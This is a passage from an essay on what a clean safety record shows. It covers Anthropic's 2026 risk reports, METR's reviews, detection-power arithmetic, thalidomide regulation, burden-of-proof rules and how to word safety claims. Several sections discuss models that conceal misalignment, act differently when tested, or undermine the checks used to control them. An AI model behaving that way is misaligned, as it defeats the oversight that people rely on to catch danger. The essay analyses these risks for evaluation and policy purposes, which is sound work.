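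Under Ord and colleagues' formula, which allows for the chance that an argument is flawed, a rating can reasonably rise for this reason. Suppose the argument gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe, and the company would estimate the chance at 1 in 100 if it knew the argument was unsound. If the incidents lower the company's confidence in the argument from 99% to 95%, its overall estimate rises from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,700.

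Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. Without them, a reader can tell that Anthropic is more worried than before but not what would prove the rating wrong. Mowshowitz also notices a problem with the claim that the arguments still support "very low". One of those arguments is that the risk from deliberately built-in misalignment is "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so on Anthropic's own scale it should be at least "low".

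### Why silence counts as evidence

Anthropic's argument about misalignment in the August report has eight main claims. Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Much of the argument depends on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks people use to evaluate and control them. Other claims are roughly that a severe problem is unlikely because nobody has seen the signs it would produce. These claims rely on the unstated premise that Hinton identified in arguments from ignorance, that if there were a danger, we could expect to have evidence of it. Anthropic accepts that premise because of Claim 1.

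Suppose an engineer starts with a 10% credence that a model is dangerously misaligned. Months of testing and monitoring have a 95% chance of revealing misalignment if the model can't hide it, and a 5% chance if it can. How much a clean record should lower her credence depends on how likely she thinks it is that a misaligned model could hide its misalignment.

| Credence that a misaligned model could hide | Overall detection power | Credence in misalignment after a clean record |
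|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 14% | 8.7% |

In the top row, the clean record is strong evidence. But about two-thirds of the remaining 1.5% is the possibility that the model is misaligned and can hide it. This supports one of Mowshowitz's objections. Anthropic claims it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that was widespread in a model's behavior but unknown to the company. Mowshowitz replies that if such misalignment had gone undetected, people would probably not have stopped its effects either. The protections needed in that case are mostly the ones that had already failed to detect the misalignment.

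Anthropic's evidence that its models are bad at hiding comes partly from tests in which they do poorly at tasks such as reasoning without showing it or disguising what they are doing. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but doubts this evidence, and compares the phrase "in evals" to the "in mice" that many medical headlines should include. A model that is good at hiding might also hide that ability. Anthropic lists this possibility among its report's limitations, along with the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

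One reply is that abilities usually develop gradually, so people would have caught earlier models hiding badly before any model could hide perfectly. Anthropic relies on this continuity in its February report when it treats experience with past models as evidence against deception that would spoil its evaluations. But this works only if the ability doesn't arrive suddenly, and the August report says it might. Mowshowitz thinks a sudden change is likely at some point, since a model clever enough to see that an attempt would fail might not try until it expected to succeed. Evidence from inside a model would help because it doesn't depend on what the model chooses to show, and Mowshowitz finds some of Anthropic's evidence of this kind reassuring.

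Anthropic's search for unauthorized intrusions shows how hard it is to know whether a search would find the incidents that exist. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents. Mowshowitz asks why nobody had noticed them before a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. The scan had also missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and they revealed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage. This wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

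The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check on the method. But at the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three, four successes out of four rule out only a chance of detecting such incidents below about 47%. The searchers also knew what those four looked like, so an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to find. The search is good evidence that intrusions like the known ones were rare, but weaker evidence that nothing else went wrong.

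### Filters that were off

In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. In August, it disclosed that the classifiers for biological weapons had been off for part of its traffic. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that they were off for about eleven months, during which contractors had 133 million exchanges with the models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the problem earlier. It retroactively raised its February rating to "low".

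The absence of alarms while the filters were off was no evidence that the contractors' exchanges were harmless. The fact that the filters were off doesn't show that anybody misused a model either. If Anthropic kept the transcripts, running the filters over them afterward would provide evidence about whether the exchanges were harmless.

This failure did not involve deception by an AI model. A report can accurately describe what a filter does when it runs but be wrong about whether it is running. When a company assesses its own protections, it therefore needs evidence that they are switched on as well as evidence that they work.

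### What METR's reviews assert

METR's reviews of several Anthropic reports show why saying that a report does not support its conclusion is different from saying that the conclusion is false. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low, but warned that the evaluations could miss some kinds of misaligned reasoning. METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 (METR 2026). According to PulseAugur, a site that summarizes AI news automatically, METR again found the risk low but worried that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's assessment.

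METR was more critical of the part of the February report about automated research. There, Anthropic rated as "very low" the risk that AI models will speed up science and technology, including AI research itself, so much that people lose control of the results. METR argued in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report does not adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if those 16 had been a random sample and had all agreed, as many as 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed. The whole staff could also be wrong about their own model. In May, METR said it expected Anthropic to change the public report.

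The conclusion could still be true, but a weak argument for it should lower a reader's confidence a little, because a company with good evidence of low risk would probably have presented it. Mowshowitz reasoned this way about the August report's arguments on misalignment. He had expected stronger ones, and became slightly less confident that the risk was low.

In its verdict for August, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. But it thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. METR doesn't go as far as saying that they had crossed it. Benzinga reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.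 Anthropic treats the threshold as a warning that the danger may be approaching, so the models could have crossed it while the risk was still low.

How much a review adds depends on what the reviewers could see. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Reviewers who see only a report can judge whether the conclusions follow from what Anthropic says, but they have to trust its account of the evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto the 2026 review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

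### When a danger can't be ruled out

Developers sometimes adopt safeguards because they can't show that a model is safe enough without them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. It could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 could give people with basic technical training significant help toward a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, though it had not determined that the model could do so. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users, as highly capable in biology and chemistry. It did not have definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

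Developers can lose the ability to rule out a danger even if no danger has appeared. Suppose 99% of dangerous models would pass a test of biology knowledge, but so would 60% of harmless ones, because building a weapon takes more than book knowledge. A developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. If the model fails, that is strong evidence of safety, and the developer's estimate falls to about 0.3%. Passing is only weak evidence of danger, so it would raise the estimate to just about 15%. Once every new model passes, the developer can't rule out danger with this test and needs a harder one.

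The same thing has happened with tests of AI research ability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. Its rating for automated research rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. When tests saturate, developers have to rely more on staff surveys, interviews and estimates of how much faster their researchers work.

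Two later reports do not establish whether the caution of 2025 was necessary. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic says that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 has high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry. It judged that the model could not give novices enough help to develop *novel* weapons, which is harder than making known ones. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This shows that the company considers misuse by trained people a practical concern, but the scientists' use of a 2026 service doesn't show what Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent could have done for an amateur in 2025.

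Safeguards make it harder to tell whether a model would be dangerous without them. Nobody will use the model to build a weapon if it is harmless, or if it is dangerous but the safeguards work. A year in which nobody does so is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the model would have been without safeguards, just as the Apollo quarantine could not show how well the laboratory would have contained a real microbe. A trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help would be better evidence.

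Neither company's decision was a finding that its model was dangerous, but the lack of later proof of danger does not make the classifications false alarms.

### Is the risk from current models low?

Those who think the evidence supports low risk rely on more than tests. They argue that today's models are poor at acting covertly, that a catastrophe would take several successful steps, and that each step gives people a chance to notice. Anthropic also has a lot of experience with its models at work, since Claude writes most of the code that goes into its products. If a model often sabotaged that code, people would probably have found out.

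The main objection is that black-box tests, which look only at what goes into a model and what comes out, cannot support such a claim by themselves. A harmless model and one that behaves well only when it thinks it is being checked could give the same answers in every test, in which case more tests would not tell them apart. Heavy internal use is similarly limited. It can rule out frequent sabotage, but not a rare attempt at an important moment.

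This objection is right about what the tests can show on their own. But low risk could still be a reasonable conclusion if there are other grounds to think a model able to deceive its testers so thoroughly is unlikely to exist yet. The disagreement is then about how good those grounds are. Mowshowitz doubts several of them and is inclined to call the risk "medium", but also thinks catastrophic harm in the near term is clearly still unlikely. So a skeptic of a company's argument can be fairly close to the company's view of the present risk. They differ more about whether the same kind of argument will work for stronger models, which may be better at deceiving their testers.

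Any agreement also applies only to particular models at a particular time. METR's November verdict concerned the models Anthropic had on July 15, nearly four months earlier. A company that wants to know whether its newest model is safe has to show that the older evidence still applies to that model, or collect new evidence before the next model replaces it.

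## What should people do and say while nobody knows?

By the time evaluators have assessed one set of AI models, people are already deciding whether to use newer ones. They have to act on incomplete evidence, and often have to describe it to somebody else, who may take "we have found no problem" to mean that there is none.

### The best outcome and the reasonable choice

In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor who should choose a treatment even though she knows it is not the best one available. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, traces the case's structure to an earlier book by Donald Regan and discusses Michael Zimmerman's version. The doctor, Jill, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B would partly cure him. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and her evidence doesn't favor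 either. In fact, A is the cure. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

| Jill's choice | Possible outcomes and their values | Expected value on her evidence | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), 50% each | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), 50% each | −25 | −100 |
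| No drug | Permanent complaint (0) | 0 | 0 |

Jill should give John drug B, even though drug A would turn out best. If a colleague gave him A on a hunch, John would recover fully, but the colleague would still have risked John's life over a skin complaint.

It can be right to refuse a system that is in fact safe, and wrong to use a system even if no harm follows. People who judge decisions by their results tend to miss this, as the participants did in Dillon and Tinsley's spacecraft experiment.

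Philosophers disagree about what Jill ought to do. On the objective view, she ought to give A because it is actually the best option. According to Tanyi and Andrić (2016), this view implies that risk has no effect on whether an act is right. Zimmerman defends the prospective view, that she ought to choose the option with the highest expected value given her evidence. He argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. If the objective view were true, Jill could be certain that giving B was wrong. But a conscientious Jill would still give B, so Zimmerman concludes that the objective view is false.

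Smith replies with a case about another doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. Harry has no idea how probable the outcomes are. Either of two treatments might leave the patient unable to use a hand, while doing nothing might leave her unable to use a foot, which would be less bad. A reliable colleague has told him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would still do nothing, to avoid the worst outcomes. He would then be deliberately doing what is wrong on the prospective view, so Zimmerman's argument would also refute his own view. Smith concludes only that the argument is faulty, not that people ought always to avoid the worst outcome.

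One could also say that both answers are correct, because they answer different questions. Giving A would turn out best, and giving B is reasonable for Jill. Zimmerman objects that Jill asks one question and wants one answer. But B is the only answer she can use until she learns more. If a laboratory told her that A was the cure, it would become reasonable to give A, although the drug itself would not have changed.

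### How much doubt is too much?

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI program that recommends drug doses. Using the program gains 10 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is unsafe, while refusing it yields 0. If q is the hospital's credence that the program is unsafe, the expected value of using it is

10 × (1 − q) − 1,000 × q = 10 − 1,010q.

This is above zero only if q is below 10/1,010, or about 1%. At a credence of 2%, using the program has an expected value of −10.2, so the hospital should refuse it, even though it is 98% sure that the program is safe and that refusing means giving up a gain of 10.

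A perfect test would have a 98% chance of showing that the program is safe, and the hospital would then gain 10 by using it. Otherwise, the hospital would refuse the program and lose nothing. The test is therefore worth up to 0.98 × 10 = 9.8.

A test that detects 90% of unsafe programs and gives no false alarms is worth 7.8, after allowing for the 0.2% chance that the hospital will use an unsafe program and lose 1,000. A test that detects only 50% is worth nothing, because the hospital would refuse the program whatever the test showed. Even a clean result would lower its credence that the program is unsafe only to 1.01%, just above the limit.

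A test can also be worth less because the hospital is already fairly confident that the program is safe. If its credence that the program is unsafe is 0.5%, then without a test it should use the program, for an expected value of 4.95. A perfect test would raise that to 9.95, so no test is worth more than 5.

In practice, the hospital will not have exact numbers. Feldman uses Jackson's case to argue against philosophers who turn to expected value because nobody can tell which act will have the best results. Feldman objects that this does not solve the problem, because people often can't work out expected values either. But the hospital only needs to know whether its credence is above or below 1%. If its staff can't tell, that is a reason to look for more evidence before they use the program.

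The limit also depends on the stakes. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then pointed it at his head and asked whether to pull the trigger, he would reasonably say no. He would have the same evidence as before, but much more would depend on whether he was right.

### Frances Kelsey's refusal

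Laws often settle such decisions with a burden of proof, a rule that determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In September 1960, the drug company Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a month earlier.

West Germans were taking a million doses of thalidomide a day in 1960, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. This seemingly impressive record was a poor way to detect birth defects, because the harm appeared in the baby, months after the pregnant woman took the drug.

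The FDA explains that manufacturers had to provide evidence of a drug's safety before they could sell it. However, if officials didn't act within 60 days, the drug went on the market automatically. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Kelsey recalled this happening at least once. So although the law required Merrell to provide the evidence, Kelsey still had to act in time to keep its drug off the market.

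Kelsey found that Merrell had sent too few doctors' reports on thalidomide, and that most of them were testimonials rather than sound studies. She asked for better evidence, then rejected a second set of studies as flawed. Each time Merrell resubmitted the application, a new 60-day period began. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she thought at first only that Merrell had not proved the drug safe, not necessarily that it was unsafe.

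Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says that Kelsey could deny the application only if she could prove the drug unsafe. The FDA's description of the rule fits the events better, since she kept thalidomide off the market for months without that proof. The law of the time also let the agency refuse a drug if it had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe.

In December 1960, a British medical journal published reports that thalidomide could cause painful nerve damage. By late 1961, it was clear that the drug also caused severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application, according to Global Health NOW. Thalidomide harmed thousands of babies in other countries, and it harmed some in the United States because Merrell had already given pills to more than 1,000 doctors for trials.

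Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide made her famous once the birth defects were discovered, but it was already reasonable in 1960, before anyone knew about them. If the drug had been harmless, she would have kept a useful sedative from Americans for a while, and her decision would have been just as reasonable.

In 1962, Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also stopped them from selling a drug just because the FDA had failed to respond in time.

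### Two rules for the same chemical

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden of proof on the government. It let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order a company to test one, it generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard to do without tests. Companies had to notify the agency before making a new chemical, but they did not have to test it first, and they could start production if the agency did not object within 90 days.

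Even good evidence of harm was not always enough to justify a ban in court. In 1991, a federal court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, which causes cancer, partly because the agency had not shown that milder restrictions would be inadequate.

Congress revised the law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first showing that a chemical may be risky, and it must reach a decision about each new chemical before a company can sell it. The European Union had gone further in its 2006 chemicals law, under the motto "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance per year must register it, with information about its hazards, before selling it. Registration does not require proof that the substance is safe.

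Suppose 100 of 1,000 untested substances are harmful. A rule that allows each substance until somebody shows it is harmful lets all 100 harmful ones onto the market. A rule that bans each substance until somebody shows it is safe keeps those 100 off the market, along with the 900 harmless ones. Under either rule, chemists can have the same 10% credence that any given substance is harmful, and the rule gives them no reason to change it.

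The rules affect whether people find out more. A company has little reason to pay for a test that might show its substance is harmful, unless it needs the data to sell the substance.

### Permission to release an AI model

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, organized the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass people at essentially all intellectual tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly backs the idea. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates.

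The sentence they signed states what people must establish before anyone may build superintelligence. It does not state that superintelligence would be dangerous. If there were a safe way to build it but scientists could not agree that it was safe, the prohibition would remain.

One objection to a temporary ban on superintelligence is that it could become permanent, because scientists may never be able to show that something is safe before anyone has built it. Supporters can point out that physicists gave good reasons to think the first atomic bomb test and the Large Hadron Collider would be safe before either went ahead. But those physicists had a well-tested theory of what would happen, and nobody has one for superintelligence. Whether this is a reason to reject the ban or to keep it depends on how much people would lose by waiting.

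The US government began to control the release of existing AI models before Congress passed a law about it. An executive order set up a voluntary review before release, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), in which senators ask for a permanent framework in law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to require a license for publicly distributing an Anthropic model, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). In July, the administration approved a broad launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the Center for American Progress says formalized the practice of government approval.

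Senator Adam Schiff announced a bill called the MONITOR Act in a press release of December 3, 2026, carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the bill, which is not law, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from September, also not law, that would instead give the government the power to block models.

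These two approaches can lead to opposite results when nobody knows whether a model is safe. If officials can only block a model, and they are too busy or too unsure to do so, the company can release it. If the company needs their approval, it has to wait. US drug law switched from the first approach to the second in 1962, when companies could no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA hadn't objected.

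The standard of evidence also matters. Officials who are allowed to block a model on slight suspicion can be stricter than officials who approve anything that passes an easy test. Hashim and colleagues report that independent organizations would evaluate the models under the MONITOR Act. The strength of an approval as evidence of safety would therefore depend on how likely their tests were to detect dangers.

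### Precaution, and what it costs

The case for precaution is strongest when the harm would be severe and permanent. A hospital that refuses a program this year can adopt it next year after more tests, but it can't undo a fatal overdose. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent serious or irreversible environmental damage.

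Scientists usually put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a new effect exists. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson accepts this as a rule for deciding what goes into textbooks, because it keeps scientific knowledge reliable. But it would not be rational for an official to ignore every sign of danger short of scientific proof.

Some harms are also too small to detect. In one of Hansson's examples, a substance gives five in 1,000 people a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. Another substance raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. This also causes about five extra cases, but they can't be distinguished from normal variation. An official who ignored undetectable harms would act only on the liver cancers.

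The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that refusing something can also cause serious harm, and that this harm may be just as uncertain. A rule against every choice that might cause serious harm may forbid both approving a drug, because it might kill people, and refusing it, because people might die without it. Such a rule gives no guidance, and Sunstein thinks it seems to give some only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

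Delaying a decision can be deadly. Some heart attack patients probably died because doctors took so long to recognize the value of streptokinase, though nobody can say which patients an earlier decision would have saved. Hansson points out that societies often spend much more to save people they can identify than to save the same number of people they can't, and he finds this hard to justify.

In the hospital's decision, refusing the program had a value of 0. Suppose instead that refusing it has a value of −30, because some patients would suffer from dosing errors that the program would have prevented. The hospital should then use the program if its credence that the program is unsafe is below about 4%. At 2%, using it still has an expected value of −10.2, which is better than −30.

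Sunstein's objection therefore applies to rules that count the dangers of only one option, not to refusing a system after comparing the dangers of both. If an unsafe program would lose a million instead of 1,000, the hospital should refuse it unless the hospital puts the chance that the program is unsafe below about 1 in 25,000, even if refusing would lose 30. Sunstein also accepts that extra caution can be reasonable when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability.

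### Should people assert only what they know?

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert something only if they know it. When a company says its pump is safe, a customer can fairly ask "How do you know?" It would also sound absurd for the company to say "This pump is safe, but we don't know that it is," even though that is true of any pump that is safe without its maker knowing it. The company can sensibly say that another maker's pump is safe without that maker knowing it, or that its own pump was safe before it knew. This may be one reason why people so easily confuse being safe with being known to be safe.

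Lotteries provide another argument for Williamson's rule. If one of a lottery's million tickets wins, somebody who hasn't heard the result should not say flatly that her friend's ticket lost, even though it almost certainly did. Similarly, an engineer who knows only that 1 in 1,000 of a factory's pumps has a certain flaw should not say "this pump doesn't have the flaw". But she can say that a pump picked at random has a 99.9% chance of not having it, because the factory's record is evidence of that.

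Some critics think Williamson's rule asks too much. De Havilland's engineers could not have known that the Comet's cabin was safe, because it wasn't. If they told an airline that it was, they broke the rule, although the court of inquiry found their trust in the cabin reasonable. Williamson can answer that people sometimes break a rule without being to blame, like a driver who speeds because her speedometer is faulty.

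The philosopher Jennifer Lackey offers a different kind of counterexample, a teacher whose religion keeps her from believing in evolution but who teaches it because she recognizes that the evidence supports it. She can't know what she doesn't believe, yet she seems to be telling her pupils the right thing. A spokesperson who privately distrusts a pump but accurately passes on what the engineers have established may be in the same position. Lackey concludes that a speaker needs good grounds for a claim but not necessarily knowledge. Another critic, Matthew Weiner, thinks the basic rule is just to say what is true.

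For safety claims, the choice between these rules often makes little difference. Even on Weiner's view, a speaker needs some reason to think that her claim is true, so a company that hasn't checked whether its pump is safe should not call it safe. This is compatible with Manheim's concession that a system can be safe despite our ignorance, since the complaint was about what people claim. A company that doesn't know whether its pump is safe can usually say something weaker that it does know, such as which tests the pump has passed.

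### What a listener needs to hear

A statement can satisfy all of these rules and still mislead. Kaas and Habli, who call safety claims fallible knowledge, suggest judging how people communicate them by the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
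- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

They apply the maxims to imagined conversations about the AI system that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. In one, a regulator asks whether a version that does not receive patients' ethnicity, gender and age would perform differently. The developer says the company hasn't trained such a version, but has reason to believe that leaving out these details would not reduce the risk of bias. This is a good answer because it separates what the company has not examined from what it expects.

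Kaas and Habli also approve of a less convincing answer, which they think suits a patient with no technical background. When the patient asks how the doctor can be sure that the system will judge her correctly, the doctor says that there are always risks, that the machine only assists, that its predictions agree with the doctor's own judgment, and that the doctor is confident. But the doctor and the machine could make the same mistakes, and the patient doesn't learn how often either is wrong. She would understand "the machine was wrong about 3 of the last 100 patients" without any knowledge of AI.

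This weakness comes partly from the purpose Kaas and Habli give to such conversations. They assume that the system is safe and that the speaker wants to persuade the listener of this as efficiently as possible. But a listener usually can't assume that the system is safe, so she needs an answer that would have been different if the system had been dangerous.

Grice's maxims also explain why "there is no evidence of harm" can mislead even when true. Listeners normally assume a speaker is giving them the relevant information she has. If nobody has looked for harm, that is the most relevant thing she could tell them, so when she doesn't mention it, they may conclude that somebody has looked.

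People pay attention to the amount of evidence when they can. In a 2004 study of arguments from ignorance, the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn asked participants to judge arguments that a drug had no side effects because experiments had found none. Participants found the argument more convincing when it mentioned 50 experiments than when it mentioned one, but they could make this distinction only because the argument gave the number.

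### Four different reports

A speaker can avoid the ambiguity by choosing the wording that fits her evidence.

| Wording | What the speaker needs | Example for an infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Shown safe | Grounds good enough to know that the risk is below the stated threshold | A guard limits every dose to a harmless amount, and engineers have verified both the guard and the hardware it runs on |
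| Tested with this detection power, and nothing found | A clean search and an estimate of its detection power | Testers looked for dose errors with a method that catches 90% of such flaws, and found none |
| Not examined | An accurate account of what nobody has tested | Nobody has tested the pump next to a mobile phone |
| Shown unsafe | Grounds good enough to know that the risk is above the stated threshold | The alarm failed in 12 of 100 simulated power cuts, and the threshold was 1 in 1,000 |

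"No evidence of harm" could describe any of the first three. All four can apply to the same pump, because each concerns one particular hazard. A company that reports that it searched for dose errors and found none should not let customers think it has also tested the alarm.

A study also needs enough power to detect the specific harm in question. Suppose researchers study 1,000 people exposed to each of Hansson's substances. They would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one case of the rare liver cancer, but only about a 14% chance of finding a statistically significant increase in lung cancer, even if they knew its normal rate exactly. Finding no effect in 1,000 people would therefore be good evidence against the liver cancer risk but almost none against the lung cancer risk.

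If testers can't estimate how likely their tests were to detect a problem, they can at least describe what they did. Results that neither clear a model nor prove it dangerous also need their own wording. Anthropic, for example, reported that it could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make weapons.

A clean search with a stated detection power also gives people what they need to make a decision. A hospital with a 2% credence that a program is unsafe can work out that a clean search with 90% detection power lowers this to 0.2%, below its limit of 1%. If the company says only that it found no problems, the hospital can't do this calculation.

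### Rewriting a safety claim

Suppose a company advertises an AI program with the sentence "Our assistant is safe for hospitals, and there is no evidence that it has harmed a patient." The sentence does not say what the assistant does, what harm the company has in mind, how much risk it considers acceptable, or whether anyone has looked for harm. If the company had the evidence, it could write this instead:

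> Version 4 of our assistant drafts medication instructions for adults leaving the hospital, and a pharmacist reviews every draft. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 approved drafts contain a wrong dose. Between March and June 2026, an outside team compared 40,000 approved drafts with the original prescriptions and found no wrong doses. In a separate trial, the team caught 95 of 100 errors that we planted. Nobody has examined drafts for children or drafts in languages other than English. This statement applies only to version 4 and expires on June 30, 2027.

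A reader can check whether the evidence supports the claim. By the rule of three, 40,000 clean drafts would rule out an error rate above 7.5 in 100,000 if the team caught every error. If it caught 95%, the upper bound is 3 / (0.95 × 40,000), or about 7.9 in 100,000. Even if it caught only 85%, the bound would be 8.8, still below the 10 in 100,000 that the company claims. A reviewer should ask whether the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, because the team's true detection rate could then be much lower.

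People can also say what would count against the new claim. If a hospital found five wrong doses in its next 10,000 approved drafts, the company would have to explain them or withdraw the claim, because with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1 in 250 batches of that size would contain five or more errors.
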